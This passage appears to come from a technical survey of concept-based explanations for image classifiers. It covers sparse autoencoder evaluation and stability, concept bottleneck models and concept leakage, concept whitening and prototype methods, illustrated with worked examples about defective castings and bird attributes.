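Looking at example patches is subjective and too slow for thousands of units. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies the vision transformers CLIP and DINOv2, requires explanations to be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments and usable for precise changes to a model's behaviour. Two 2026 studies tried to measure understandability on a larger scale.

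Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE units with labels people had already given to images. They trained SAEs on embeddings from the vision transformers of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The labels covered bird attributes, such as a striped belly, and objects in everyday scenes.

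For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues looked for up to three units that together fired on the images with the attribute and on few others. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. Allowing several units is important because SAEs often split one concept across units. If one unit fires on half of the striped bellies, another fires on the other half, and neither fires on anything else, each has an F1 of 0.67, but the pair has an F1 of 1.

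A unit might match "striped belly" only because birds with striped bellies tend to live in reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph, for example making a solid breast spotted, and left the bird and background as they were. They removed bad edits with an automatic classifier and by hand. They then checked whether the matching units switched on for the new attribute and off for the old one:

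$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average change, between −1 and 1, in whether the matched units are active. If adding spots switches on the units for "spotted" in half of the pairs and switches off the units for "solid" in 40% of them, the score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. CaCE applies the same idea to a class score instead of a unit, and both depend on the quality of the generated images.

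Unlike some other scores, these scores distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one, which had random weights, and with random activations. Their matching score was clearly lower for both baselines, and TAPAScore was almost zero. An existing monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a unit, barely changed. This suggests that a high value on that score is weak evidence of what training has achieved. A random unit may score well because CLIP already places similar images close together.

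Larger dictionaries did not always give better concepts. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 units, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Units in the larger dictionaries evidently correlated better with the attributes but responded less reliably when only the attribute changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. All the SAEs matched the attributes much less well than linear classifiers trained directly on the embeddings, so the embeddings contained information that the units did not isolate.

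*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) needs no concept labels in advance. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 by 4 grid over the image. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a unit and proposes what the unit responds to. It then uses this proposed concept to predict the unit's activations on other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 means the proposed concept does not help.

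Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using three image collections. The SAEs reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but their interpretability scores ranged from 0.02, for a TopK SAE that explained 95% of the variance, to 0.43. Several other common interpretability measures did not agree with these scores or with one another.

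The low scores have several possible causes. Captions lose visual detail, and many of the proposed concepts were generic, so a unit with a clear visual meaning could score badly because it is hard to describe in words. The basic SAEs were also barely sparse, with about half their units active at once, so their results are weak evidence of how better-tuned SAEs would score.

Chiaburu and colleagues found evidence that the score is meaningful. Shuffling the captions at random reduced one SAE's score from 0.35 to about −0.01. In a small survey covering only two units and 14 images, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

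CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 are general image encoders, not classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Both studies therefore test whether units are understandable, but not whether a classifier's decision depends on them. Their advice on dictionary size may also not apply to CNNs.

### Different dictionaries from different runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different units. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) regard stability across runs as a minimum requirement. They argue that if two SAEs lead to different explanations of the same mechanism, the explanations can't both be correct.

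The toy dictionary shows that even a stable set of concept vectors does not determine which concepts an analyst finds in an image. With $K = 2$, an SAE can write (3, 4) as 3 and 4 on the first two vectors or as 5 on the third. Two encoders with identical dictionaries could therefore produce different codes for the same activation and both reconstruct it perfectly. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An analyst using one encoder would find two concepts in the image, and an analyst using the other would find a single, different one.

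They identify three causes and propose a remedy for each. A standard SAE allows only positive activations, so it may need separate units for a direction and its opposite. The first variant, AbsTopK, also allows negative activations. The second, iSAE, adds a penalty that keeps concept vectors nearly perpendicular if they fire together. In the toy dictionary, it would push (0.6, 0.8) away from the other two vectors. The third, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

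Nelson and colleagues trained each variant several times and matched units across runs. The table shows the similarity of the matched concept vectors (1 means identical directions) and the overlap between the sets of active units (1 means the same units). The artificial data came from a known dictionary of 4,096 random vectors. The real data were DINOv2 activations, and the SAEs had 4,096 units, with 40 active at a time.

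| SAE | Artificial data: similarity of vectors | Artificial data: overlap of active units | DINOv2: similarity of vectors | DINOv2: overlap of active units | DINOv2: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

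An overlap of 0.519 means about 27 of the 40 active units have a match in the other run. On artificial data, the full set of remedies makes the SAE almost perfectly stable. On DINOv2, the best variant raises the number of matches only to about 30, and iSAE-ME, which reconstructs the activations most accurately, lowers it to about 21. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training the more complex encoder. The iSAE-ME result also means that lower reconstruction error does not indicate more stable concepts.

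DINOv2 is a vision transformer, and the study includes no CNN. Until someone tests stability on CNN classifiers, training several SAEs and comparing their units would be sensible. A unit that appears in only one of five training runs is a poor explanation for a classifier's error.

### Dead, split and merged units

Some units never fire because their input to the ReLU is negative for every image. Their output is always zero and their encoder weights receive no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive them. A dictionary of 8,192 units may therefore contain far fewer than 8,192 concepts. Nelson and colleagues add a loss term to all their SAEs to prevent this.

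Splitting affects removal tests as well as matching scores. If one unit responds to straight scratches and another to curved ones, removing either has little effect on the score for "defective", and an inspector might conclude that scratches hardly matter. In a related failure called absorption, a general scratch unit doesn't respond to some scratches, such as curved ones, because a more specialised unit responds to them instead. Someone looking only at the images that activate the general unit most strongly would not notice that it misses these scratches.

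The sparsity penalty can also merge concepts. Suppose that (1, 0) represents a pinhole and (0, 1) a shadow, and that the two nearly always occur together in the photographs. One unit in the direction (0.6, 0.8) then incurs a smaller penalty than two separate units, so training may produce a single concept for "pinhole with shadow". The SAE receives no information that engineers treat the two as distinct. Adding photographs of pinholes without shadows should make training favor separate units.

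### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE can reproduce almost all the variance in the activations and still lose what the classifier uses. For example, one channel in a layer might have a variance of 100 across images, while another, which responds to pinholes, varies independently with a variance of 0.2. An SAE that reproduces the first channel perfectly and replaces the second with its average explains 99.8% of the variance, about the same as Sharma's. If the class "defective" has weights of 0.1 and 10 on these channels, the first contributes 0.1² × 100 = 1 to the variance of the logit and the second contributes 10² × 0.2 = 20. The SAE therefore loses 95% of the logit's variance.

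Running the rest of the classifier on the reconstructed activations would reveal this loss, because the predictions would change. ConceptSHAP's completeness score is this kind of test. Sharma ran the classifier on reconstructions only as a baseline for the removal tests, so the reported drops exclude any effect of the reconstruction itself. If an SAE's reconstructions change the predictions a lot, its units may be clear to a person and still miss a pattern the classifier relies on.

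### Names given after the fact

People or software name an SAE's units after training, and these names can mislead in the same way as names for ACE's clusters.

Rao et al. automatically name the units of an SAE trained on CLIP features. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so their method can give each unit the word from a list whose text embedding is closest to the unit's dictionary vector. In one picture of a ball pit, the active units have names such as "colourful", "spheres" and "fence". However, every unit gets a name, even if no word on the list fits it well. An ordinary CNN classifier has no text space, so naming its units this way would need an additional link between its activations and language.

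Rao et al. then use the named units as a concept bottleneck for a new classifier. The names become part of the classifier's explanations, so an error in a name affects the explanation of every prediction that uses the unit.

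## Networks built or retrained to contain concept layers

An engineer can avoid misnaming a network's units by choosing the names before training. She lists the concepts an inspector would use, labels example images with them, and trains the network so that particular units match those concepts. The explanation is then part of the classifier's calculation, but the training has changed the classifier.

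### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived an older design in which a model predicts named concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. To convert an ordinary CNN, they resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a loss that pushes each unit towards its concept's label. The training images need both concept and class labels, but the trained model can classify new images without any labels.

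Let $g$ be the part of the model that turns an image $x$ into concept values, and $f$ the part that turns those values into a prediction. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training them:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and fits $f$ to the true concepts, so $f$ receives predicted concepts only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts.
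- Joint training fits both parts at once.

Joint training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ is the error on the label $y$, $L_{C_j}$ is the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to sequential training.

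Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. In one, an Inception-V3 network identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. In the other, a ResNet-18 graded arthritis in about 36,000 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The table gives the error rate for the birds and the root mean square error (RMSE, roughly how far off a typical grade is) for the X-rays.

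| Model | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes | X-rays: error in grade | X-rays: error in concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Unconstrained network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

Koh and colleagues measured the unconstrained network's concept errors by training linear classifiers on its activations afterwards. The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays. On the birds, it raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by about 6.5 with the other two training methods. A network that learned the attributes as a side task, without having to pass its prediction through them, had the lowest error rate on the birds, at 16.2%. The attribute labels therefore helped, and the loss of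 accuracy came from forcing the prediction through the attributes.

On the X-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the unconstrained network. Koh and colleagues sketch a reason for a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. With $k$ concepts, $d$ input numbers, and concept noise whose variance is $\rho$ times that of the label noise, the avoidable errors of an independent bottleneck and a standard model satisfy, for large datasets,

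$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \le \frac{k/d + \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and the concepts have a tenth of the label's noise variance, the ratio is at most 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Bottlenecks should therefore help most when a noisy label depends on a few concepts that have little noise, although real CNNs are far from linear.

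The attribute labels in the bird dataset were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. All birds of a species therefore share the same 112 labels, which makes the attributes unusually informative about species. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that a classifier given the true attributes of this dataset reached 100% accuracy. Few factories will have a list of concepts that determines the class so completely. The vote also allows a unit to predict "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow from its beak.

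Another experiment suggests that concept units respond to more than their concept. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The unconstrained network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the bottlenecks 48% to 50%. Each attribute belongs to several species and so appeared on several backgrounds in training, which made the background a poorer clue to the attribute than to the species. But the bottlenecks' attribute errors were about twice as high as on the original photographs, so their units probably still relied partly on the background.

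### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the class depends on the concepts alone, a person can correct a concept and recompute the prediction, which is called an intervention. Suppose the score for "defective" is $2a - b$, and a positive score means the item is classified as defective. If the model predicts $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, the score is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. If an inspector sees that concept $a$ is present and sets it to 1, the score becomes $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$, and the prediction changes to "defective".

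Intervening on a bottleneck model's concept values shows exactly how its output depends on them. Setting "pinhole" to 1, for example, shows the effect of that value on the output, but not whether the model would detect a real pinhole. CaCE instead changes the concept in the image.

Koh and colleagues simulated a perfectly informed helper who replaced predicted concepts with the true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when the helper corrected every concept, as expected, because its $f$ had learned from true concepts. On the birds, the helper corrected related attributes together, such as all those for wing colour, and only if that part of the bird was visible. These results are optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species can differ.

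High accuracy did not guarantee useful interventions. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made a joint X-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$ slightly worse. Among the bird models, the joint bottleneck was the most accurate, but interventions did not improve it. Its $f$ used logits instead of probabilities, and Koh and colleagues suspected that their rough way of setting a logit to "present" or "absent" was part of the reason. A version that used probabilities responded better to corrections but misclassified 22.4% of the birds instead of 19.9%.

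### Concept leakage

A jointly trained model can raise its accuracy by storing extra information in its concept values. Suppose half of a factory's castings have no pinhole, a quarter have a small, harmless one and a quarter have a large one that makes them defective. The bottleneck has a single concept, "pinhole", with value $a$. Joint training could settle on $a = 0.1$ for no pinhole, 0.6 for a small one and 0.9 for a large one, with a "defective" score of $a - 0.75$. With a concept threshold of 0.5, the model gets both the concept and the class right every time. But it predicts the class from the size of the pinhole, which is not one of its concepts.

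If an inspector corrects the 0.6 to 1 because there is a pinhole, the score rises from −0.15 to 0.25 and the model rejects a sound casting. Replacing every concept value with its true value, 0 or 1, lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. This is concept leakage, where a concept unit carries class information beyond the concept it is named after.

Margeloiu and colleagues gave an early warning in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using the same X-ray and bird datasets. According to Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, their saliency maps showed that a unit can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. Saliency maps are hard to read reliably, but the background experiment by Koh and colleagues also supports this finding. Mahinpei and colleagues, also in 2021, showed that continuous concept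 values let $f$ exploit information about other concepts or the class.

A concept unit can encode more than whether the concept is present, and it can also detect the concept from the wrong feature. A unit that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot encode the size of a pinhole, but it could still detect "pinhole" from the yellow line that runs along castings from a faulty mould. If the line and pinholes always occur together in the data, no score based on the concept values would reveal that the unit detects the line instead.

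### Measuring how much leaks

A direct measure compares the model with the best possible prediction from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the surplus:

$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_f - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\, 0)$$

In the castings example, the true concept allows 75% accuracy at best and the model reaches 100%, so $\Lambda = 0.25$. A model can leak and still score zero if it makes enough mistakes elsewhere to keep its accuracy below the best that the true concept allows.

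*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young" because this helps it predict "male". To detect such cases, the paper selects the concepts whose true values correlate least with the class and trains two simple classifiers on them, one using the true values and the other the predicted values. If the classifier using predicted values predicts the class much better, those values must contain information other than the concepts.

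Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, written $I$. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$, predicted value $\hat c_i$ and label $y$, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\ I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\big)}{H(y)}$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any concept. In the castings example, $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is a pinhole removes 0.31 bits, and the leaky value removes all 0.81, so the CTL is 0.50/0.81, or about 0.62. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. It is positive if the predicted values of "scratch" and "stain" say more about each other than the true values do.

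Accuracy alone can miss large differences in leakage. On a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks that both predicted every concept and class correctly. Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones lowered one model's accuracy by 67 percentage points and did not harm the other. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage measure CTL and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84, on the coloured shapes. CTL is therefore a useful warning, but it does not replace testing interventions.

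The same experiments identified several causes of leakage:

- A small $\lambda$ leaves the concepts free to drift. Raising it reduced leakage, but not to zero, and values above about 10 made the class harder to learn.
- Logits leaked more than probabilities, since a yes-or-no concept needs only two values and a logit can take any.
- Incomplete lists gave more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons with complete ones.
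- A final part $f$ that was too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. For example, if a class requires exactly one of two concepts, no linear layer can express the rule, but joint training can distort the concept values until one can.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) also use information theory in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They found that the number of features and concepts strongly affected leakage, and that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

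A low score can be misleading as well. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four architectures, with one training run each.

| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore do not need to carry hidden information, but they also do not explain its prediction. The scores are meaningful only for a model that predicts from its concepts, which an analyst has to check separately.

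### Hard concepts and concept embeddings

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it and to train $f$ on true concepts. Parisini and colleagues measured CTL and ICL close to zero for such hard bottlenecks on all their datasets. However, rounding lowers accuracy. In the castings example, a hard bottleneck cannot exceed 75% accuracy because it cannot distinguish small pinholes from large ones. Adding "large pinhole" to the concept list fixes this, and is easy once someone knows that the concept is missing.

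Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, go in the opposite direction and give each concept more room. For every image and concept $i$, the network produces one vector $v_i^+$ for "present", another $v_i^-$ for "absent", and a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The class prediction uses the mixture

$$m_i = v_i^- + p_i\,(v_i^+ - v_i^-)$$

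For a casting with a large pinhole, the "present" and "absent" vectors might be (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1). With a probability of 0.75, their mixture is (0.75, 0.70). If an inspector sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (1, 0.9). For a small pinhole, the "present" vector might be (1, 0.2), so the second number still describes the pinhole's size after the correction, and interventions no longer destroy this information. Training also randomly replaces some predicted probabilities with the true ones, which prepares the model for corrections.

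CEMs reach high accuracy even with few concepts. Parisini and colleagues report that removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy on the bird images almost unchanged. They conclude that extra information in the vectors accounts for most of the accuracy, which seems right, since a tenth of the concepts can hardly explain as much as all of them. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage between concepts in ordinary bottlenecks but increased it in CEMs. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise argues that CEMs may be less interpretable than standard bottlenecks.

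Good results under intervention are also harder to interpret for CEMs. Because training often selects the vector that matches the truth, the network can learn to put better information about the class into that vector. Correcting a concept would then improve the prediction partly by selecting the vector with better class information, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on the bird dataset and one synthetic dataset, but not on the other three.

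### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists in practice are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign when the representation keeps the information about the class that the list lacks, and when each concept's own information stays in a part that an intervention can change without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, he adds a loss for the prediction the model makes after every concept has its true value:

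$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The notation $C := c$ means that the true concepts replace the predicted ones. A leaky model like the one for the castings would do badly on this loss, because the replacement erases the size of the pinhole. A model that stored the size in a separate unit would do well.

He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 attributes. A hybrid model with 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled ones, trained with a large weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with no room for leakage. The hybrid's concepts were about as accurate, and it gained more from interventions. Both models end in a linear layer, so he compared their weights. Of the five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same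 in both models. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they are a less convincing defence of the explanations. The hybrid's gain of 26 percentage points must come from information that the 22 concepts lack, and 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The top five concepts could therefore be the same for both models even if the hybrid bases many of its predictions mainly on unnamed units.

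Whether this matters depends on what the user needs. The hybrid works well for a birdwatcher who wants to correct a wing colour and get a better answer, but not for an inspector worried about shortcuts, because the yellow line could be encoded in any of the 500 unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga considers shortcut learning a legitimate concern but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. He also argues that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list gives only a partial explanation of the task. Unlike the hybrid, however, such a model explains its own predictions in terms of its list, even if many of those predictions are wrong.

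### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive. Parisini and colleagues describe a popular alternative, in which a language model proposes concepts for the task and a model such as CLIP turns each concept into a vector. Projecting an image's embedding onto these vectors gives concept scores, and a new final layer learns to predict the class from them. Gupta and Narayanan credit Yuksekgonul and colleagues with extending bottlenecks to post-hoc explanations. The same projection also works on an existing CNN's activations if someone supplies CAVs for the concepts.

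This removes the need for concept labels but does not prevent leakage, because the scores are continuous and the final layer learns from predicted concepts, as in sequential training. If castings from the faulty mould have slightly higher scores for "rough surface" because of their yellow line, the final layer can use the difference. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing these models on datasets that have concept labels, to find out whether the named concepts drive the predictions.

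Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models still tend to be less accurate than unconstrained networks, which implies that their concept lists are incomplete too. They also need concepts that people can put into words and that a general model such as CLIP can recognize. This is reasonable for animals, but CLIP's training data probably included few close-up photographs of defective castings. Some versions add a side channel that passes information from the image directly to the class. This recovers accuracy, but the named concepts then explain only part of each prediction.

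### Concept whitening

Concept whitening changes a network less drastically. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces one normalisation layer of a trained CNN with a module that gives each chosen concept its own axis. The network can also use the layer's other axes to make its prediction.

They start from a weakness of concept vectors in ordinary networks. If a layer's channels are strongly correlated, activations stretch out along one direction, and vectors for unrelated concepts can point almost the same way. The usual remedy, batch normalisation, gives each channel a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations. Whitening removes them as well:

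$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^{\top} W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector at one image location, $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the channels vary together.

Suppose two channels have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Scratches typically give the activation (2, 1) and stains (1, 2), so the cosine similarity between them is 0.8. Batch normalisation would change nothing, because the means and variances are already right. The whitening matrix

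$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.49 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.49 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (2, 1) into (2.24, 0) and (1, 2) into (0, 2.24), and the similarity falls to 0.

In this example, the concepts land exactly on the axes. In general they do not, so a rotation has to follow. Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation, and Chen and colleagues use this freedom to find the rotation matrix $Q$ that gives each concept's example images the largest average value on that concept's axis:

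$$\max_{q_1, \dots, q_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i=1}^{n_j} q_j^{\top}\, \psi\big(z_i^{(c_j)}\big) \qquad \text{with } Q^{\top} Q = I$$

The vector $q_j$ is the axis for concept $j$, and $z_i^{(c_j)}$ is the activation for the $i$-th of the concept's $n_j$ example images. Most training steps improve the classification, and after every twenty batches one step improves the rotation. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so the classifier's training images need no concept labels.

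Chen and colleagues applied whitening to four pretrained CNNs that classify photographs of 365 kinds of place, with concepts such as "airplane" and "bed" cropped from another collection. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy changed by −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points. In a ResNet-18, they also measured the ratio of the similarity between images of different concepts to the similarity between images of the same concept. The average ratio was 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. An ordinary network with an added loss for telling the concepts apart had a ratio of 0.85, so learning to recognise concepts does not by itself separate them.

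Whitened axes also generally ranked images of their concept above other images more reliably than CAVs or the best single filter. Whitening had an advantage in this comparison because only the whitened network had been trained on the concept examples.

To measure an axis's importance, Chen and colleagues shuffle its values among the test images and divide the new classification loss by the original. A ratio of 1 means the axis made no difference. The "airplane" axis mattered for "airfield" but not for "bedroom". Like removing an SAE unit, this tests whether the network uses the axis, not whether the axis is named correctly.

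The name can mislead, especially in early layers. In the second layer, the images that most activated "airplane" showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and those for "bed" had warm colours. Chen and colleagues take this to show how the network builds up a concept. The images are informative, but someone who reads only the label would think that the second layer detects aircraft.

In a case study of skin lesions, the concepts were "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm", chosen because the dataset recorded them. A patient's age is not a visual pattern, so a doctor who learned that the "age" axis was important would still not know what the network had seen in the image.

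Whitening forces every pair of axes to be uncorrelated, but some concepts, such as airplanes and sky, occur together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict and propose groups of axes that can correlate within a group. Most axes also have no name, because the experiments aligned only three or seven concepts at a time, and the classifier could still use the other axes. The yellow line on the castings could therefore have a large effect without appearing on any named axis.

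### Prototype patches

ProtoPNet uses examples instead of a list of concepts. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) add a layer of prototypes to a CNN. Each prototype is a vector that represents a typical part of one class. The network slides every prototype over the activation map and calculates its squared distance from each location (*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, 2020). It converts these distances to similarities, which a final layer weights and adds up for each class. Every prototype corresponds to the nearest patch of a training image, which a person can look at.

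*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird that ProtoPNet classifies as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of sparrows in the training photographs. ProtoPNet needs only class labels for training, and Chen and colleagues report that it is about as accurate as the corresponding ordinary network.

The comparison is part of the model's calculation, but the reason for a match is open to interpretation. Two heads may be close in the network's activations because of their colour, their shape or the blurred leaves behind them, and a reader can't tell which from the pair of patches. Gupta and Narayanan describe an extension that lets people mark prototypes the model should not use, which is a way to intervene in models without named concepts. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023)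 found that many prototypes never took part in a prediction in most of the prototype models they examined. Showing all of a model's prototypes would therefore suggest that it bases its decisions on more of them than it does.

### Which network the explanation describes

Suppose a factory uses a CNN to reject castings, and a customer asks why it rejected a particular batch. The engineers train a bottleneck model on the same photographs and find that it rejects the batch because of pinholes. This explains the bottleneck model's decision, but the CNN may have rejected the batch for a different reason.

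Similar accuracy doesn't show that a new network works like the original. In the bird experiments, the unconstrained network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs and the joint bottleneck 19.9%. From these figures alone, the two could disagree on anywhere from 2.4% to 37.4% of the photographs. Even if two models agree on every image, their reasons can differ. With castings from two moulds, one network could rely on pinholes and another on the yellow line. Concept labels make a difference in reasons more likely, because they are meant to push the new model towards the reasons experts would give.

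This problem does not arise if the factory has not yet chosen a classifier. The engineers can then compare the bottleneck model's accuracy, leakage and response to corrections with those of other candidates. If they install it, its explanations describe the model in use. A hospital might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy so that radiologists can correct a model's findings. If a complete list of concepts cannot be compiled, Parisini and colleagues advise concluding that the data do not suit a concept-based model.

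A new model can still give hints about an old one, because both learned from the same photographs. If an incomplete bottleneck for the castings is more accurate than its concepts allow, something else in the photographs must predict the label. The engineers would then have good reason to test whether the old CNN uses it too, for example by painting over the yellow line.

In concept whitening, Chen and colleagues let the other weights adapt during the extra training, which helps the concepts separate but produces a new classifier. Whitening and rotation can be reversed exactly, so an analyst could instead freeze the network, view a layer in the new coordinates, and convert the activations back before passing them on, without changing any prediction.

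Gautam and colleagues try to avoid retraining altogether. Their method, KMEx (K-Means Explainer), keeps the trained network's encoder, meaning all the layers before the final classifier. It runs k-means on the encoder's vectors for each class, much as Boubekki and Clemmensen do, and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. It then replaces the classifier with a rule that assigns each new image the class of its nearest prototype. Users see the training images closest to each prototype. Gautam and colleagues report that the converted models match the originals' accuracy on various datasets.

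KMEx's developers say it is not a post-hoc explanation in the strict sense, because it produces another model. Since the encoder is unchanged, KMEx can show which images the original network places close together. It cannot show how the original network reaches its decision, because the last step is different. Suppose the original classifier labels a casting "defective" if the first number in its vector is larger than the second. The prototypes are (4, 0) for "defective" and (2, 2.5) for "sound". The original classifier labels a casting at (3, 2.5) "defective". But the casting is about 2.7 from the "defective" prototype and only 1 from the "sound" one, so KMEx labels it "sound".

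KMEx and the original classifier could be equally accurate yet predict different classes for some images, as long as KMEx corrects about as many of the original's mistakes as it makes new ones. Gautam and colleagues therefore propose comparing the two models' predicted probabilities as well. Reporting the share of images on which both models predict the same class would also help an audit, because on the rest KMEx explains a prediction that the deployed classifier did not make. The same check applies to a post-hoc bottleneck, which also keeps the encoder and replaces the last step.

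## Tests that run several methods on the same classifier

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a trained classifier uses, so the concepts that ACE, CRAFT and the autoencoders extract can't be checked against a known correct set. If one method returns jerseys for the basketball class and another returns the ball, either or both could be right.

According to the ECLAD paper by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, researchers usually judge extracted concepts by eye, ask participants to judge them, or use images labelled with the attributes they contain. Human judgement tends to favour the concepts that people expect a classifier to use. Image labels can also mislead, because a concept activated by photographs labelled "snow" may represent the snow or the skis in them. The ECLAD paper therefore creates its own images, in which the position of every part is known.

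### Letters with a mask for every part

Each image contains one or more characters on a background, filled with plain colours or textures such as cork. The generator also saves a mask of the pixels that each part, or "primitive", covers. Some primitives determine the class, and the others appear equally often in both classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Irrelevant parts |
|---|---|---|
| AB | A cork-textured A, or a green B | Plus sign, background |
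| ABplus | A foil-textured A, or a green B | Several symbols, background |
| Big-Small | A blue B 100 pixels high, or one 40 pixels high | Plus sign, background |
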